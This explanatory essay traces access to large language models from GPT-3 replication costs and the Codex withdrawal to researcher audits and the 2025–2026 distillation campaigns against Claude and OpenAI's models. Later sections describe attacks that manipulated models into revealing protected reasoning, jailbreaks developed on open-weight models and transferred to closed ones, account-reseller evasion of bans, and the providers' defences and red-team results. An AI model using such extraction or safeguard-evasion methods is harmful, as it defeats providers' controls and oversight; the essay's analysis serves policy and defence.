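No real project pays exactly that. The team will reach only some fraction U of the chip's top speed. It will need K times as much computing as the final run takes, because of experiments and failures. And it may pay only a fraction D of the list price, because it owns its chips or has agreed to rent them for a long time. So:

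budget = $820,000 × K × D ÷ U

A team could succeed with $1 million if it used half of the chips' top speed (U = 0.5), spent as much on the final run as on everything else (K = 2) and owned its chips, which Cottier assumed would cut the price by 70% (D = 0.3). The formula then gives $984,000. He thought only the leading laboratories could do all of this. The only team he knew of that had reached utilisation as high as 50% was at Google.

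A team with $10 million could be much less efficient. It could run its chips at 30% of top speed, use five times the computing of the final training run and rent the chips at a 37% discount for a one-year commitment, costing about $8.6 million in total. Cottier thought that four people with a combined two years' experience of training fairly large models could manage it. Such a group probably wouldn't have $10 million, though, unless a company or government paid.

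EleutherAI, for example, reached about 38% of top speed, and the final run took about two-thirds of its computing, so K was about 1.5. With the same figures, the formula gives a cost of $3.2 million at list price for a model of GPT-3's size, or $2 million with the one-year discount. These estimates are probably too low, because larger models are harder to train and because Stella Biderman, another leading member of the project, told Cottier that the team had probably been a bit lucky to succeed after so little testing.

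### Was computing the main barrier?

Cottier concluded that limited access to computing slowed others down the most, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times, and that the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000 to collect. Black told him that EleutherAI had been short of chips rather than skill. The group first used free computing from Google, which was not enough, and then relied on donated time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware.

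Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had produced a "GPT-3-like" model by itself. But his definition required at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, which already excluded anyone who couldn't afford that much. He also acknowledged that salaries are a poor measure of how scarce a skill is. When pressed, Black put the chance that EleutherAI had the necessary skills at only 40–50%.

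EleutherAI's members also reportedly stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, the group's failure to match GPT-3 is less clear evidence that it lacked chips, though people may well lose interest in a goal they lack the resources to reach.

Cottier thinks that Google and DeepMind mainly lacked knowledge of how useful a model as large as GPT-3 would be; computing was not the main obstacle for the richest companies. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google could have trained a similar model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Google finished PaLM, its first model that clearly beat GPT-3, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper.

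The API helped spread knowledge of what GPT-3 could do. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper, and few people searched for GPT-3 online in the six weeks after it appeared. In mid-July 2020, early API customers began posting examples on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing working software, and searches rose from 1–2% of their peak to the peak in about two weeks. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor speeding up imitation. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

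He could not tell how much of this came from the API and how much from the paper or from inside knowledge. DeepMind had already started on larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, although one of Gopher's authors told him that GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push". GPT-3's success therefore probably encouraged competitors, but it is less clear that selling access encouraged them more than the paper alone would have. If it did, API-only access partly undermined its own purpose, because it withheld the weights from competitors but also showed them that the model was worth imitating.

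Computing costs also cannot explain why outsiders had to wait two years to download a comparable model. AI21 Labs, a startup, had probably trained one by June 2021. If it had published the weights, the replication lag would have been little more than a year. But AI21 had a product to sell, DeepMind wanted to limit harmful uses, and the other developers kept their models private for reasons of their own. High costs limited how many companies could end OpenAI's control of the capability, and for another year none of those companies was willing to release its weights.

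### The cost of running a copy

Someone who obtained the weights of BLOOM or OPT-175B still had to pay for inference. Rethink Priorities estimates that a person could spend $240 to rent enough computing to run BLOOM for a day and produce 150 million English words. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would have cost $4,000. But using the API required almost no technical skill, whereas setting up BLOOM might take an excellent computer science graduate three months.

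A well-funded organisation could also afford larger uses. Producing as much text as 1% of a year's tweets would cost about $160,000 in computing ($88,000 to $260,000), plus $250,000 for staff. Cottier estimated that the largest deployment anyone would find worthwhile would cost $2.6 million, or about 20% of the cost of developing such a model (10% to 68%). The percentage depends heavily on the model. By his estimates, $2.6 million is about 5% of what OpenAI spent on computing for the GPT-3 project and 43% of what Meta spent on OPT-175B.

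Cottier later decided he had greatly underestimated the largest deployments. He now thinks the most commercially successful language models use much more computing in deployment than in development. His evidence included figures from Facebook, which devoted about 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, and Google, where inference took about 60% of the energy used for machine learning.

The cost of running the model matters more to a company that wants to compete with OpenAI than to a small group that wants to escape its rules, because the small group can rent a few chips for a day and stop when its money runs out. Training can't be cut short in the same way, since a model that is a tenth trained is of little use. Cottier therefore still regards training as the greater barrier.

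### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI kept control of a capability for much less time when the model was cheaper to match. In April 2022 it announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and let people use it only through OpenAI's service. Four months later, in August, the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model with similar abilities, and let anyone download the weights.

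According to Cottier, Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's total. Its developers also had A100 chips, which he again counted as up to six times as efficient as the V100. The smaller total and better chips together would make Stable Diffusion about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3, or around $330,000 if GPT-3's final run cost $12 million. The formula for a newcomer's budget gives nearly the same figure for a single training run at list price and 40% of top speed. OpenAI does not appear to have published DALL-E 2's cost, so we cannot tell whether Stable Diffusion, its rival, was cheaper.

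Stable Diffusion's developers had probably started before DALL-E 2 came out, so building it took longer than the four months between the two releases. Image models may also have been easier to produce for technical reasons, which Cottier had not looked into. And Stability AI, unlike DeepMind or AI21, was willing to give its model away. But many more organisations can afford to try when a model costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and only one of them has to publish the weights. From August, anyone whom OpenAI's filters refused could use Stable Diffusion instead.

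## Codex in 2023: research that depends on a provider keeping a model available

A scientist who wants to repeat a study usually needs the model that the original researchers used, whereas a customer who loses access to a model can often use a comparable one instead. Under API-only access, only the provider can supply the original model.

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing model, that it would withdraw the model that Thursday. OpenAI had built Codex from GPT-3, training it mainly on public code from GitHub, and had offered it as a free, limited trial since 2021. Willison (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people were using Codex for many things besides code.

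Researchers were among those affected. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, counted 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with Codex in their abstracts. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) reports at least 100 research papers and more than 800 results on Google Scholar. These are counts of search results, so they include some papers that only discuss Codex and miss others that used it without saying so prominently. A reasonable rough estimate is about a hundred affected studies.

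After many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), a spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, defended the decision to withdraw Codex by saying it had always been a free trial with heavy limits on use, unlike OpenAI's widely available models. That is a fair answer to a business that built a product on Codex, but it doesn't help someone trying to check a published result.

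The concession was also narrow. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve. AI Snake Oil complained that it was unclear who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that access would last only "for a limited period of time".

### Why a newer model will not do

OpenAI advised Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then used. If a researcher follows this advice, repeats a Codex experiment and gets a different result, the original study may have been wrong, or the two models may behave differently. Without access to Codex, the researcher cannot find out which.

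The problem also affects models that stay on sale, because providers update them. In 2023 OpenAI offered fixed versions, called snapshots, but maintained each one for only about three months. Some academics concluded that their field should stop relying on such models for comparison. In April that year Anna Rogers proposed that reviewers should not require authors to compare their work with a closed model whose results others cannot reasonably repeat. Willison (2023) shared the proposal with his readers in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*.

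### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured how much an update could change. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts on eight tasks, with the models' randomness set low. These are some of their results:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
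|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Programs that passed exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Programs that passed without the surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

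GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers asked the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

Many readers took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper had shown a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from a long, expensive first stage of training that the developer does not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and happens regularly, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays for a given prompt.

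Kapoor and Narayanan also found a flaw in the mathematics test. Every number in its early version was prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have got full marks. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed the opposite. They judged both versions equally bad at the task.

Chen and his co-authors then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 other numbers, which gave the figures in the table. The two teams chose their non-primes differently, which may explain why GPT-4's fall from 84.0% to 51.1% seems to contradict the reply. Kapoor and Narayanan left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the models could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of non-primes are even or end in 5. A model that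 spotted only those and called everything else prime would score about 84%. GPT-4 could therefore have got its March score without being good at finding factors, though other patterns of answers could produce the same score.

The programming results support the reply more clearly. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, so the test software rejected it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

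The happy-number results support the same conclusion. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Asking for working raised the March score to 83.6% but the June score only to 35.2%, because the June version did not follow the instruction and gave only an answer. The June version may still have been able to do the sums with the right prompt.

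Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction matters much less for repeating a study than for judging whether OpenAI had made its product worse, since a researcher who reuses the published prompts will get different results either way. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that changes in behaviour make it hard to use a provider's API for reliable products or for research that others can repeat.

### What researchers can test with queries

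Even if a provider never changed a model, an API would allow only some kinds of research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide access into five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probability of each token;
- fine-tuning the model;
- inspecting its weights and internal calculations;
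- changing those internals while it runs;
- having background material, such as training data, earlier stages of the model or smaller versions of it.

In a sample of 66 AI safety papers published since 2020, only six relied entirely on an API. Five of these evaluated what models could do or how they behaved, and the sixth studied how well models withstand attacks or unusual inputs. None of the six tried to explain a model's inner workings or to train a model to behave better. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with publications from five AI companies and laboratories, whose staff could often study their own models. Among the 18 papers from universities, five used an API and ten used open-weight models.

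Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access strongly influenced which projects they took on. Downloading an open-weight model did not always solve the problem. One researcher wanted to study how models handle variables, as when a user says that x stands for a certain word and then keeps using x. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this easily, but EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model did it poorly, so there was little point in studying how that model worked on the task.

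Eight interviewees complained that providers disclosed too little about their models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had not been trained that way. This made the explanation useless, though the observations were still valid.

The same limits apply to audits, in which outsiders check a model for risks. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries can reveal a failure but can never rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. For example, an auditor who can only query a model can test whether it panders to users' politics by holding many conversations and looking for signs of pandering. Access to the model's internals would also let the auditor train a classifier to predict from them whether the user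 had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to users' politics.

Deeper access also helps an auditor find failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a model's safeguards, which is more efficient than searching without them. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had hidden. Records of the training data and the developer's own tests can show an auditor where to look.

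Attacks and fine-tuning already worked, but several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought techniques for reading a model's internals were too immature to support confident claims about safety. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accordingly treats queries as the minimum an audit needs. Queries provide direct evidence about a particular system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only while the provider keeps running the version the auditor tested.

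### The risk of copying

Providers have good reason not to give every researcher the access that Casper and his co-authors want, since it raises the risk of a leak. Some information that looks harmless can help someone copy the model. Sharing a few weights is probably safe, but certain combinations of weights and internal signals may be enough to work out the remaining weights. Bucknall and Trager add that announcing a model's size can give rivals a target, and that even the model's ordinary answers are useful for distillation.

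As a compromise, auditors could send their tests to the developer's servers, which would run them on the real model without releasing the weights. The auditors could first develop the tests on a mock version. Or they could work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts could cover both arrangements. Casper and colleagues suggest that staff may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because developers regularly hire one another's employees.

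No system was yet both flexible enough for serious audits and secure enough for developers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different levels of access affect the risk of model theft as an unanswered question. Until someone answers it, a developer can cite security when it refuses a request for access, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the concern is justified.

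### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Researchers can get into trouble even with ordinary access, because testing whether a model's safeguards work often requires asking for things that the provider's terms forbid. Their prompts look just like those of people who want to misuse the model.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviews the policies of six developers. It cites Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether the generator produced images that might infringe copyright. The closures cut off people who were looking for evidence against the company, though they do not prove that it wanted to silence critics.

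Such suspensions seem to be uncommon. It is harder to know how many researchers avoid certain tests because they fear losing an account that their other work depends on. Few of the six developers had an adequate appeals process.

Researchers may also face legal action. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by exceeding one's authorised access. The US Department of Justice has said that it will not prosecute people doing security research purely in good faith, but companies can still sue them under the Act.

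The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly offered one for security research, such as looking for ways to break into their systems. Harrington and Vermeulen could not establish that any of the six companies protected people who tested whether a model gave dangerous or biased answers.

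Someone planning misuse could exploit a safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher. But developers can make exceptions. For a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through special APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers used secure laptops to prevent abuse.

### Access and retirement by 2026

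Several developers also give researchers free or cheaper access, but they usually choose who receives it and for what. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits to a US government research programme for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic gave credits to the same programme, but not for research on model safety. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend reducing this control by having an independent body run an access programme for closed models.

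*AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, by the US government agency NTIA, records that several respondents to the agency's consultation also wanted legal protection for research into AI risks.

Later proposals deal with the terms of access in more detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers how much of a model evaluators can access, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. An EU code of practice requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a common set of access levels and warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests.

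OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before it retires a model, but Codex users had three days. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, specialised models, including newer ones with the Codex name, get at least three months. The original Codex was a free trial, though, and its nearest equivalent today is probably a preview model, which OpenAI can withdraw with two weeks' notice.

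Fixed versions also last longer than they did in 2023. The technical site Private DevOps notes that OpenAI will shut down one version of GPT-5 in December 2026. That version has the date 7 August 2025 in its name, which suggests that it will have been available for about 16 months. This is enough time to run most experiments, but other scientists may want to check a result years after its publication.

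Researchers also have to choose a fixed version of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an API name that the provider can redirect to an updated model. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

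A longer notice period only delays the loss of access, but a provider that keeps the weights can bring a model back. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Under that definition, OpenAI could delete the weights, or it could keep them and reopen the model to researchers, as it agreed to do with Codex.

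## Distillation campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

A competitor can learn a great deal from a model's ordinary answers through distillation, which means training another model on them. This doesn't require the deeper access that researchers often want but developers won't sell. Anthropic can't avoid supplying the training data, because a reply that solves a customer's programming problem is also a worked example for another model.

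Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when a rival distils their models without permission. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, the resulting model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. A provider can try to limit the outputs but cannot control the copier's computing power.

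### Answers, judgments and reasoning

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, lists three things one model can learn from another: its answers, its judgments about which answers are better and why, and its reasoning.

The model that learns is called the student, and the one it learns from is the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers much as GPT-3 learned from web pages, by predicting each token and adjusting its parameters when it gets one wrong. The teacher's judgments are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A strong model can do the scoring quickly.

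Reasoning traces are usually more useful for distillation than final answers because they contain much more for the student model to imitate. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which doesn't show the student how to reach it. The trace might run to thousands of tokens, and the student can learn from every step as the teacher model splits the problem into parts, tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again.

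A small academic experiment suggests that relatively few good reasoning traces can improve a model considerably. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Thirty questions make a rough test, and the team had carefully picked its 1,000 examples from about 59,000. The model had also already been through long and expensive training, so the traces probably taught it to make better use of knowledge it had.

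Providers therefore hide the traces and show customers a summary at most. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Anthropic returns a reference that its own servers can use to look up the original. In both systems, only the provider should be able to turn what the customer holds back into text.

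Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also hides it from honest customers. A developer whose program has gone wrong can't read the reasoning that led to the mistake, and an outside auditor loses one more source of evidence.

### The February allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

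| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways round politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. DeepSeek's requests were unusual, though. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. In others, it asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the alternatives so it could train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

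Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A copier can start collecting a model's answers almost as soon as the model is released, though this doesn't immediately give it a comparable model. The developers who set out to match GPT-3 had to start from scratch with a published paper.

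Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. An account that took a month to send them would make about 22 requests a day, which a programmer might easily make in a morning. Any cap low enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers, and a copier could get around a halved cap by doubling the number of accounts. Shevlane's query quotas therefore work only when a provider can tell which accounts belong together.

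Anthropic looks for signs of distillation in the pattern of requests. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and the computer systems the requests came through. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but it described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders could not check it.

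Another difficulty, raised by Fortune (2026), is that this conduct is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice. Chinese companies are not the only ones to have distilled OpenAI's models, since Elon Musk's xAI has admitted doing so.

### Regional restrictions and resellers

None of the three companies was allowed to buy access to Claude, because Anthropic does not sell it commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Without the rule on subsidiaries, a Beijing company could open an account through an office in Singapore. Anthropic cites national security as a reason for the ban, and The Hacker News (2026) also quotes "legal, regulatory, and security risks."

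The ban keeps out ordinary Chinese customers as well as AI laboratories, and resellers serve both. They open large numbers of accounts in countries where Claude is on sale, often with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys, and pass their customers' requests through them. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

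In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, which makes the competing Kimi models, was secretly sending some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces to train its models.

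Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude from May to July. Some were relayed to serve Moonshot's customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the exchanges, so the figure is an upper limit on how many Moonshot added to its training data.

Traffic per account varied widely across the other campaigns. The last column below shows Anthropic's traffic figures divided by the number of accounts and days.

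| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The row for Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) includes only the exchanges in which the company used Claude to clean up captured reasoning traces, and is based on the assumption that all of them passed through the 273 accounts. Quotas might have caught or at least slowed Zhipu and Alibaba, but they would not have helped against Moonshot, whose accounts were less active than many personal accounts.

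The campaigns continued after the publicity and bans in February. Alibaba alone made more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, over nine times the total that Anthropic had reported for all three companies. DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July, compared with 150,000 in the earlier report. Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic, which would explain some of the increase. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

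Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also sent requests on behalf of DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When several companies use the same reseller, it is harder to tell which company a request came from, so Anthropic's figures for each company are probably less certain than they look.

A company can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any prompts itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged other people's conversations. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran the service to collect its users' exchanges. A developer can ban the accounts used for such conversations, but it cannot recall transcripts that have already been sold.

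The customers of these companies knew the least about what was happening. Anthropic describes a person, probably connected with the Chinese army, who uploaded surveillance-camera records of one individual and asked Moonshot's Kimi whether the individual was behaving abnormally. The request went to Claude. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords in the same way. Anthropic could report these details only because Moonshot, in trying to benefit from a rival's model, had let Anthropic see what its customers were sending.

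### The July campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that people had tried to extract hidden reasoning from its models during the summer. They had manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a form the customer could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its database.

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the group by 28 July.

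At the peak, this was about two suspicious requests per user per day, too few for a quota to catch. The total was a thousandth of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's February report, though a successful extraction would have yielded more valuable material than an ordinary answer. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

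OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It did not know whether all the operators were working together, and it did not say how many of the 15,000 users belonged to the cluster. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. When asked, OpenAI said it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may be sensible, since publishing the evidence would help later campaigns avoid detection, but it gives readers less information for judging the attribution than Anthropic's reports, which named the kinds of evidence Anthropic had used.

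The evidence for the weakness is stronger than the evidence for the accusation against Moonshot. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's systems. They published their findings in August in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. OpenAI confirmed the problems they reported, and the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks after the providers acknowledged the report.

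### What the accused companies say

Moonshot denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial came before both companies' September reports. It also concerns only how Moonshot built one model, so it doesn't settle whether people at the company sent requests to Claude or relayed customers' questions to it.

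OpenAI had suspected since early 2025 that DeepSeek was learning from its models. In exchanges with the reviewers of their paper on R1, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its training data came from the web and so included text written by other AI models. Their reply was about R1, so it does not address Anthropic's allegations about 2026.

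Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's claims in October.

### Defences and their measured effect

Anthropic now tries to connect suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because banning them one at a time had little effect. It may also require proof of identity from the owners of accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from China, Russia or Iran. Claude summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model also stops new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, which restricts honest developers as well.

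On 12 October Anthropic said that, because of these and newer measures, distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the new system's three parts: Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier to block extraction, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up significant revenue.

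The 90% to 99% range is wide, since a tenth of the reasoning still gets out at one end and only a hundredth at the other. The figure covers reasoning traces, not ordinary answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some copiers have found a method it hasn't noticed.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the safety system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags fewer than one innocent request in a thousand. The share of blocked requests that are innocent depends on how rare extraction attempts are. If 1,000 of every million requests were attempts and the system caught them all, a 0.1% rate would also flag 999 innocent requests, so half of everything it blocked would be innocent. At that rate, a customer who sends 20 innocent requests a day would be wrongly flagged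 about once every seven weeks. Most people could tolerate that, but developers of automated systems that send thousands of requests would have to plan for it.

OpenAI measured its defences by having six AI models attack its own systems and adapt their methods to what worked, rather than by counting real extraction. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and the safeguards it was released with. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the new safeguards, they succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports a fall from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning produced in the current request.

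If 15,000 accounts each made one attempt of the first kind, about 8,100 would succeed at the old rate and about 30 at the new one. For the second kind, about 3,400 would succeed at the old rate and 135 at the new one. Real operators may do better or worse than the test models, and they can keep trying. But a lower success rate means more failed attempts, each of which gives OpenAI another chance to notice them.

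The old figure is worrying because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than a month after it had ended the July campaign, and its own attackers could still recover earlier reasoning more than half the time. Closing the accounts had stopped one group but had not made extraction hard. In November, OpenAI was still banning or restricting thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

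All these results come from the companies that built the defences. Nobody outside those companies has repeated OpenAI's test or audited Anthropic's count, and both companies have commercial reasons to tell rivals that copying no longer works.

Safeguards on one model can also lead copiers to switch to others. While developing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

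### Does hiding the reasoning protect the capability?

OpenAI's November page also describes an experiment on how much a rival gains from the hidden reasoning traces. Its researchers trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what an ordinary user can see: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

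They then tested both students on cyber tasks. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces usually did better after this first round of training. After the researchers trained both students further with reinforcement learning, the student with the exact traces led only when it could use the most computing the team tested for working out answers. With less, the student that had seen only summaries did better.

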